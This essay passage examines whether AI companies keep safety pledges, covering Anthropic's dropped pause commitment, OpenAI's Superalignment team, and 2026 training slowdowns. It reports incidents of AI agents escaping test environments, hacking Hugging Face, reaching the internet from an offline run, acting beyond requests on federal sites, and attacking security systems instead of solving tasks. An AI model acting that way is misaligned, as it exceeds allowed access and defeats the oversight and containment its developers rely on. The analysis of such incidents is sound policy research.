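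The critics reply that employees had told them the policy was binding, in Habryka's case more than a dozen times. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes TIME as reporting that Anthropic's leaders used the promise for years as evidence that the company would withstand market pressure. The 2023 policy also encouraged this reading, since a footnote on how it would measure risk said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed itself to pausing alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

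Anthropic didn't use the escape clause, which weakens it as a defence. Version 3.0 says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company had to invoke the clause. He decided against this partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans. He also thought a last-minute exit would teach other developers that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He may be right, but the people who had relied on the pledge lost it before the exception they had been warned about applied.

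The withdrawal was therefore both a permitted revision and a broken promise. Anthropic didn't owe anyone a pause in February 2026, and it had always reserved the right to rewrite the policy. But it had given people good reason to believe that the duty to pause would still exist when it was needed. People who accepted that the policy would change could reasonably expect new tests and better safeguards without expecting Anthropic to remove the central obligation because it had become too demanding. GovAI, which had thought a pause unlikely anyway, came to prefer an honest withdrawal to a commitment that Anthropic would not follow. That is a good argument for withdrawing the promise in 2026, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic for letting people rely on it in 2023.

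The persistence view fits the evidence better on everything except the pause. GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and version 3.0 commits the company to keeping the ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer and its channel for reporting breaches. Mowshowitz worries that it has lost the mechanisms and motivation that would keep it physically able to pause. But Anthropic paused training around September 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and delayed its next model in November, although no pledge required it to do either. Its shares rose at the time of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

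Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a published roadmap of goals that it can change. It logs what happens to each goal, which gives outsiders about eight months of evidence on how it treats softer promises. It finished one goal early by building an automated system to find ways around its defences against biological weapons. It compared the system with participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system matched the best human in one of the 24 combinations and did better in the other 23.

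Anthropic treated other goals more flexibly. It postponed part of an ambitious security project from May to September to work on more ordinary improvements, and in October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the project's goals. It also retired its main alignment goal, which was to use several systematic checks to confirm that Claude's training and behaviour matched the company's published constitution for the model. One check on samples of training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Anthropic had also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended.

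Dropping a check that finds nothing may be sensible, and Anthropic disclosed all of this. But the company sets its own goals, grades its progress on them and decides when to drop them. A roadmap like this is good evidence of what the company is working on, but weaker evidence of what it would do if that meant a serious loss.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years. Among AI companies' early promises, this one most closely resembles a commitment to put a share of AI labour into alignment, because it would have taken a scarce resource away from other work.

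The announcement gave no schedule for the pledge, so OpenAI could fall far behind in the first year without clearly breaking its word. Timing also affected how large a share of OpenAI's computing the team would get. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing in July 2023 and would have 1,000 by 2027. The team was due 20 units in total, which would be a fifth of OpenAI's capacity if the company handed them over at once, but only 2% if it waited until the end.

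The pledge became hard to keep almost immediately, because chips were scarce and the teams that built and ran ChatGPT wanted the same ones. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. A few days later, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after announcing it and moved the remaining researchers into other groups.

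This case is a strong example for people who think early promises are easy to make and poor evidence of later conduct. The announcement immediately attracted researchers and favourable attention, while OpenAI didn't have to provide the computing until later. It published no accounts that would have let outsiders check whether it was doing so. The case is harder to square with the view that early commitments last, since the team had famous leaders, a budget and a four-year plan. Defenders of that view can reply that the team was easy to remove because it was separate.

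Competition may not be the whole explanation. In November 2023 Sutskever joined the board members who dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman returned within days and Sutskever lost his seat on the board, so the team lost much of its influence with the people who allocated computing. The team might have fared better with a more secure sponsor. But a promise that depends on one executive's standing is easily broken, and leaders are presumably more likely to argue in a crisis.

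Some of the work outlasted the team. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued similar research there, while others carried on at OpenAI. That is good for alignment research as a whole, but it doesn't help anyone predict how a particular company will behave. An outsider who read the 2023 announcement and expected OpenAI to devote unusually large resources to alignment would have been wrong, even though Leike himself kept working on it.

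### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the real-world danger has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

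OpenAI's clause is stricter in some ways than Anthropic's 2024 clause, since OpenAI may not simply lower its safeguards to its rival's level. It is also much weaker than METR's original idea. METR wanted a company that carried on to admit that its own work had become unsafe, whereas OpenAI has to conclude that weaker safeguards would make little difference. GovAI criticised that kind of reasoning when considering what would have happened if Anthropic had kept its pledge and used its exception. A company in that position has an incentive to argue that it is adding only a little risk, even when it is adding a lot.

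OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment under the clause. Because the clause requires a public acknowledgement, this is some evidence that the company hasn't used it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI resisted a strong temptation. A developer under pressure can avoid stricter safeguards in less visible ways, by deciding that a model falls below a threshold, judging that lighter safeguards are sufficient, or rewriting the framework. The revision that introduced the clause also removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities that the framework tracks, and OpenAI said it would handle that risk through other policies.

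The cheap-talk and persistence views can both explain why the clause has gone unused. On the persistence view, OpenAI had no need of an exception because the filters and monitoring it had already built for dangerous biological requests probably cost little to keep running. On the cheap-talk view, it hasn't yet faced a safeguard expensive enough to be worth the embarrassment of invoking the clause. Telling these explanations apart would require a case in which a rival clearly gained customers or speed by leaving out a protection that OpenAI found expensive. Karnofsky expected little alarm if a company invoked such a clause in conditions like those of early 2026. If he is right, the requirement to acknowledge an adjustment might not discourage OpenAI very much.

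### Anthropic's refusal to lift its military limits

Anthropic agreed in July 2025 to supply the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million. It would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. On 24 February, the day version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei and gave the company until 27 February to agree. The government threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to cooperate.

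Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would apply the supply-chain label, which the government had previously reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that it had probably retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington, while still considering the case, refused to suspend a related designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. The two rulings let Anthropic continue working with other agencies but kept it out of Pentagon contracts. Neither was a final judgment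 on whether the government had acted lawfully.

The contract was small for Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year. The supply-chain label was much more serious, because companies that sell to the military might have to stop using Claude. Anthropic's executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. They had reason to emphasise the damage in a lawsuit, but the government had made the threat before Amodei refused, so he knew he was risking far more than $200 million.

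Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission. Outsiders can't easily check most such claims, but they could watch this refusal as it happened. The refusal is a clear counterexample to Yudkowsky's charge that AI companies break their promises as soon as keeping them would hurt the company. It fits the persistence view only loosely, because although existing limits made refusing simpler, a few leaders made the decision under a deadline and could have decided otherwise.

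### Why the refusal held when the pledge did not

*Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* links the two events in its full headline, which places the withdrawal "amid threats" from the Department of Defense. The threats probably didn't cause the withdrawal. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year, and giving up a promise about training gained Anthropic nothing in its dispute with the Pentagon. In the same week, the same leaders gave up one restraint and kept another despite serious consequences, so the company's general level of caution can't explain the difference.

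| Promise | What keeping it required | How clear it was | What rivals could gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Halting the company's main work, perhaps for years | Depended on ambiguous tests | A lead in AI | Anthropic withdrew it before it fell due |
| OpenAI's 20% for Superalignment | Giving up scarce chips over four years | Clear amount, no schedule | An advantage in products | OpenAI closed the team after ten months |
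| OpenAI's safeguards, unless a rival is careless | Continuing to run them | Depended on OpenAI's own assessment | Some customers | OpenAI has announced no adjustment |
| Anthropic's military limits | Refusing new terms | Two named uses | Military contracts | Anthropic kept them and the government retaliated |

The military limits were far more specific than the pledge to pause. Anyone could see whether Anthropic had agreed to the Pentagon's terms by the deadline, and if Amodei had given in on 27 February, his employees and customers would have known the same day. The pledge to pause depended on whether a model had reached a capability that Anthropic found difficult to measure, and whether safeguards it had barely defined were good enough. A company can abandon a promise that vague gradually, with a plausible reason at each step.

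Keeping the limits also required no new action from Anthropic. It could go on selling the same models on the same terms, and the government had to act if it wanted to change anything. A pause also means refraining from something, but it takes a lot of work at a company organised around training models. Managers have to stop projects, leave expensive computers idle and explain the delay to investors, and they have to make the decision again every week as rivals release new models. The Superalignment pledge had a similar weakness, because somebody had to approve each transfer of chips.

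Anthropic would have borne the losses in both of its cases, but different people inside the company would have felt them. The Pentagon's retaliation threatened sales but didn't force one team to give up its work to another. A long pause would have stopped the projects of most of the technical staff. OpenAI's 20% pledge would have hurt its product teams, which brought in the revenue and could argue against each transfer.

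The gains to rivals differed even more. OpenAI won a military customer, but that did little to help it build better models than Anthropic. Anthropic also gained from refusing. Its app reached the top of Apple's US download chart within days, and employees of rival companies publicly supported it. A pause, by contrast, would have given rivals time, which matters more than almost anything else in a race to build powerful AI.

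Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing the pledge could also have justified giving in to the Pentagon. If a lone pause is pointless because other developers will carry on, a lone refusal to supply the military also looks pointless when OpenAI is ready to take over. Anthropic refused anyway, so the argument that one company can't solve a collective problem doesn't fully explain its behaviour. It seems to have treated the two cases differently because pausing risked its place in the race.

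A less cynical explanation is that Anthropic's leaders still believed in the military limits but no longer believed in the pledge. Karnofsky thought that pausing alone would make the world less safe, whereas Amodei publicly defended the two limits on their merits. If so, the refusal shows that the company will accept heavy losses for a restraint it agrees with, but not that it will keep a promise after changing its mind. But a company's judgement about whether a restraint is wise may depend on how much the restraint would hurt the company. Anthropic came to regard a lone pause as bad for safety when a pause would also have been disastrous for its business, and outsiders cannot know what it would have concluded if pausing had done the business little harm.

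## What developers did when their models proved dangerous in 2026

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't expect any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Over the next nine months, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models. Anthropic kept one model off general sale and postponed the training of another.

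If a company slows down because of a rule it wrote years earlier, that shows early rules can affect what it does in a crisis. But an outsider could have predicted, without reading any of its policies, that a company would slow down after its agents attacked somebody else's computers. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the company had written down beforehand, what prompted the slowdown, what the company gave up and how long the slowdown lasted. We also need to consider other explanations, since a company that is about to sell shares or face new laws has further reasons to look careful.

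### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April, Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, it let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

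Anthropic's scaling policy no longer contained a general duty to pause, so restricting Mythos looks like a decision its leaders made at the time. The company's older habit of testing models for dangerous abilities presumably helped, since Anthropic had to know how well the model could hack before deciding to restrict it.

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Delaying sales was a much smaller sacrifice than pausing training, because a company can withhold a model from customers while it builds the next one.

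The restriction also had commercial advantages, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell tells investors that the model is powerful. But Epoch AI's findings suggest that the danger was at least partly real, so advertising probably wasn't the only reason for the restriction.

Government pressure increased afterwards. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's too. These actions came too late to explain what Anthropic did in April, but they gave both companies a reason to be careful in the summer.

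### OpenAI's slowdown in August

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work case by case to decide what could safely resume.

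OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI said it had used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor more of what its models did. Until then it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued during the slowdown.

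Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July attack. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

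OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required adequate safeguards before the release of a model at the "High" level. At the higher Critical level, it also required them during development, even if OpenAI had no plans to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security standards. On 18 August, a "significant number" of the paused jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

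On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra itself was Critical, said its safeguards were now good enough to release the model, and promised to do so soon. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Only 25 days had passed since the first warning, and OpenAI had decided for itself which safeguards were sufficient.

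The company wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures. Some of the burden also fell on customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, even if the task had nothing to do with cybersecurity. For customers using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, a flagged task would stop. OpenAI presumably knew that this would annoy some of them, and unlike the two-week pause, the interruptions would continue after the release.

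OpenAI announced within days that Astra might be Critical, though it could have waited for more tests. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's worry that companies will avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI may have found the announcement easier to make because crossing the threshold didn't require a long halt. After the July attack, it would also have looked much worse if outsiders had discovered Astra's abilities first.

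Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which is another possible explanation. Investors dislike both delays and companies whose software attacks other people, so it isn't clear which way this pushed them. Sam Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. So OpenAI couldn't assume that its closest rival would stop too.

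### OpenAI's second pause and the cancelled GPT-6.1

The new controls soon failed. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run that should have been offline reached the public internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case, its written argument for why the work was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

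OpenAI stopped the affected run. It later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had searched for other gaps. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

OpenAI's safety case had stated a condition for safety, and that condition had turned out to be false. Nobody had to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to justify a pause, as they would have with a capability threshold. Engineers usually find it much easier to check whether a model has reached the internet than whether it could replace a research team. But a false assumption about one run didn't automatically require OpenAI to stop the others, so its leaders still had to decide whether to stop them.

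Publicity may have influenced them. The wider pause came about five days after the agent's escape. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it also came only hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. In those incidents, agents searching federal websites had done things nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI may have needed five days to understand the fault, or it may have found it harder to justify continuing once the other incidents were public.

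The White House was not asking for a pause. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. Some lawmakers wanted the companies to slow down. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. A cancellation can amount to little more than a delay, because the company can use most of the work in the next version. GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by November, so customers waited at most about two months for an improved model. The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's rule against releasing a model before dealing with its risks, but on its own it is weak evidence that the rule worked, because a company might also skip a version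 that is disappointing or whose successor is nearly ready.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic was the next to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

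Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety work such as alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. Customers could still use the existing ones. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule against using a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it.

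Anthropic's pause pledge had been gone for nine months, so it did not cause the delay. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic "recently decided" to require a higher standard for its next generation of models, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted this. He did not say that a model had crossed a threshold. Someone predicting Anthropic's conduct from its written obligations would not have expected the delay.

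Support for the decision had been growing at Anthropic for some time. In September, Amodei had written that "prudence over profit" was already the company's aim, but that it now needed to slow the improvement of its models as well as invest in safety. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by late 2026, warned that automated research might advance faster than people could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. Fortune quoted Anthropic as saying that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed.

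The signatories wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they did not ask any company to do so. But if a chief executive knows that many of his researchers are worried, he has less reason to fear that a short delay will drive them away. He also has more reason to fear what will happen if he does nothing.

Anthropic had just gone public, and the six-week delay didn't seem to alarm investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85, after falling below their offer price of $83 the week before. The price before that day's rise was therefore about $91.50, so most of the recovery came before the announcement. We can't tell how much of the rest was due to the delay.

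Amodei was also trying to influence legislation. He proposed the delay and the waiting rule alongside five principles for a federal law, and said Anthropic's actions showed that it believed in them. Lotz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Washington's balance of power was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A company that expects new rules may benefit from showing lawmakers what it considers reasonable before they decide.

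### What caused the slowdowns

Comparing the episodes helps to separate the effect of written thresholds from that of incidents.

| Action | Was there a written threshold that required it? | Had there just been an incident? | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos restriction, April | No | Anthropic cited hacking ability instead | General sale of one model |
| OpenAI's first training halt, July to August | No | Yes | One kind of training for two weeks |
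| OpenAI's controls on Astra, August | Yes | Yes | Work on Astra that was not secure enough, and its release |
| OpenAI's second halt, September | No, but a safety case had failed | Yes | Training, testing and tool use of the best models |
| Anthropic's delay, November | No | No, according to Amodei | Pretraining and new general releases |

A written threshold clearly applied only to Astra. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the models that attacked Hugging Face had not reached that level. The most detailed rule in OpenAI's framework, which requires protection during development, therefore didn't cover the models that escaped. OpenAI admitted in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

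It is hard to tell which event led to OpenAI's actions in August, because the attack and the finding about Astra came within a few weeks of each other and OpenAI said that together they had added urgency. But the company's monitoring rules show some of the effect of each. After the attack, OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended this monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security to all work involving Astra.

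The threshold therefore seems to have led to extra protection for one model and a delay while engineers put it in place. The two-week halt was mostly a reaction to the attack, and OpenAI would probably have halted training after such an embarrassing failure even without a framework. It might also still have tightened security around Astra, but it would have had no agreed level for doing so, and staff could have argued about each experiment they wanted to keep running.

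Publicity gave OpenAI a reason to act quickly after both incidents, but it explains Anthropic's training delay in November much less well. Anthropic had no new scandal, although Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that pressure on the whole industry had grown as AI models appeared to evade human instructions. If incidents at one company can make another more careful, developers' incentives are less competitive than the race models assume, at least soon after a frightening incident.

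The government's influence is harder to trace. The June restrictions showed that officials could keep a model off the market, so a developer with a dangerous model had reason to test it with them first. OpenAI promised to do this with Astra. But the president's remarks in September made it unlikely that the federal government would punish OpenAI for continuing to train. Officials seem to have influenced how companies released models more than whether they trained them.

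Developers had a commercial interest in every episode, and sometimes it favoured restraint. Amodei openly relies on this in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic's delay may help it recruit and also push its rivals to be careful. But the more Anthropic benefits from a delay, the less we can infer from it about what the company would do if restraint brought no such benefits.

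In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances compel its actions in ways that aren't obvious. It is therefore risky to infer a general rule from the occasions when Anthropic was careful.

### How much the slowdowns slowed

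The sceptics think the companies gave up very little. Their best evidence is a forecast by the AI Futures Project. Lifland reports that delaying the pretraining run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the forecast slightly underestimates the effect, but even so, each week of delay would postpone those capabilities by less than a day.

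The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues. Its employees can use existing models to develop better methods, prepare data and run smaller experiments. When pretraining starts in January, the new model will benefit from much of that work.

The 14-day waiting rule could matter more because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic followed it throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, but both estimates come from the same group's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

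Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would spend each waiting period using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a company waits 14 days to use a new model that would let it do 20% more research per day. It loses the equivalent of 2.8 days of work with the old model, which it can make up in about two and a third days with the new one. The wait therefore sets research back by much less than two weeks, unless each new model is far better than the last.

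Amodei had argued in September that even "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. None of these estimates comes close to that. He also recommends that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. Gould and Bostock estimate that even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September proposal as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, which he already thought inadequate. After reading about the 14 days, he thinks that 85 km/h is more accurate and that the driver should stop the car.

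OpenAI's research also may not have slowed much in August. Fortune reported that in the middle of that month, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI was holding back its largest run but allowing smaller ones, so researchers may have replaced a few very large experiments with many modest ones. This wasn't a general halt, though it could still have been a meaningful slowdown if the largest runs produce most of the progress.

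Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that Anthropic had delayed anything. One suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a model and would spend the next six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, somebody at the company would probably expose it. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could be well placed to check the delay, though the public would learn what they found only if they were free to publish it.

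Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, raised a different objection in September, after Anthropic had temporarily slowed some of its work. He called such changes "a good first step" but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, rather than ones that companies decided on case by case. He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent harm. The next escape at OpenAI, less than three weeks later, supports that view.

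The companies reply, as Amodei did about the six weeks, that even a short delay matters a lot in such a close race. If a developer's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it. Lifland's figure doesn't contradict this, because he estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, while Amodei was describing what Anthropic might lose to its rivals. But if Anthropic's research barely slows, the company presumably keeps more of its lead than six weeks of lost training would suggest.

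The companies can also argue that they wanted the time to make their models safer, so the length of the delay is the wrong measure. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the security systems around a very hard task instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's better alignment, so the improvement can't all be due to the August slowdown. The September escape shows that good results in tests like these don't guarantee that the next training run will be secure.

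Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that stopping altogether is also dangerous. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend people against other AI. Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that racing "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. This is a reasonable argument for some continued development, but outsiders can't use it to tell when a company has moved from defending people to racing.

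Lifland agrees that powerful AI in hostile hands would be dangerous, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. The United States doesn't lead China by that many years, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and a serious attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Much of his disagreement with Amodei about a six-week delay is therefore about how long alignment will take. If Anthropic can solve its most urgent problems by January, a short delay may be very valuable. If it needs ten years, the delay is valuable mainly as practice, which Lifland also counts in favour of the waiting rule.

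### Karnofsky's prediction

Karnofsky's prediction covered only slowdowns caused by a company's own policy. Anthropic's November delay doesn't contradict it, even if six weeks is significant, because Anthropic's policy didn't require the delay. OpenAI's two general halts in training don't contradict it either, because they followed incidents.

The controls on Astra come closest to proving him wrong. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, when no model was close to the Critical threshold. The version in force in 2026 required safeguards during development, and the company paused work that lacked them. It paused even though it was not certain that Astra had crossed the threshold, and while Anthropic was saying that it did not need to pause.

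Whether this counts as slowing down significantly depends on how much of August's delay we attribute to the framework. If the framework caused the whole delay to Astra's release, it held back OpenAI's most important product by several weeks. If engineers were already rebuilding the research systems because of the July attack, the framework may have added only a few days. Some Astra work continued throughout, and OpenAI never invoked the framework to stop development of the model entirely. The Astra case therefore doesn't refute Karnofsky's prediction, but it weakens the broader claim that written thresholds do nothing when they become inconvenient.

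The reasoning behind his prediction was less accurate. He thought a company would be very reluctant to pause alone because rivals would see its pause as an opportunity. Yet OpenAI slowed down in August without waiting for Anthropic, and Anthropic delayed pretraining in November without a promise from OpenAI to do the same. By then, according to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. This may have reassured Anthropic a little. Lotz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

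But neither company risked a pause of the kind Karnofsky had in mind, which might have lasted for years. A developer can accept a few weeks' delay if it expects its rivals to have problems soon, and in 2026 the rivals did. Developers would face a harder test if a model crossed a written threshold in a quiet month, when no agent had recently escaped, and its safeguards would take so long to build that a rival could overtake them.

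## Whether the more careful developers stay the more careful

Developers became less careful in some ways during 2026 and more careful in others, but the same companies may have been the most careful throughout. If so, early conduct could still predict which companies would be more careful than others, even if it didn't predict how careful each would be. To check, we need rankings of the same companies at different times. Researchers have produced a few, mostly based on what companies did and published in calm periods.

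### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done to keep these commitments.

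They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it met the indicator. It earned nothing for keeping a promise privately, and the team ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

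OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta tied at 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. xAI had not signed the commitments, so it has no score.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%.) The next lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Low security scores are hard to interpret, since a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three security points.

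Most of the promises were easy to keep. All 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of the companies didn't make such models and got the points automatically. Giving safety staff real power is harder. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and OpenAI missed that point despite coming first overall. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a company does easy things and documents them, but weak evidence that it would accept a serious loss.

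The study offers weak evidence that early conduct reflects lasting differences between companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices already fitted the promises better. Size may also explain the gap, since the early group included most of the largest developers, which have more people to write reports. Inflection, a much smaller company, also signed in July but scored only 36.7%.

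### The AI Safety Index

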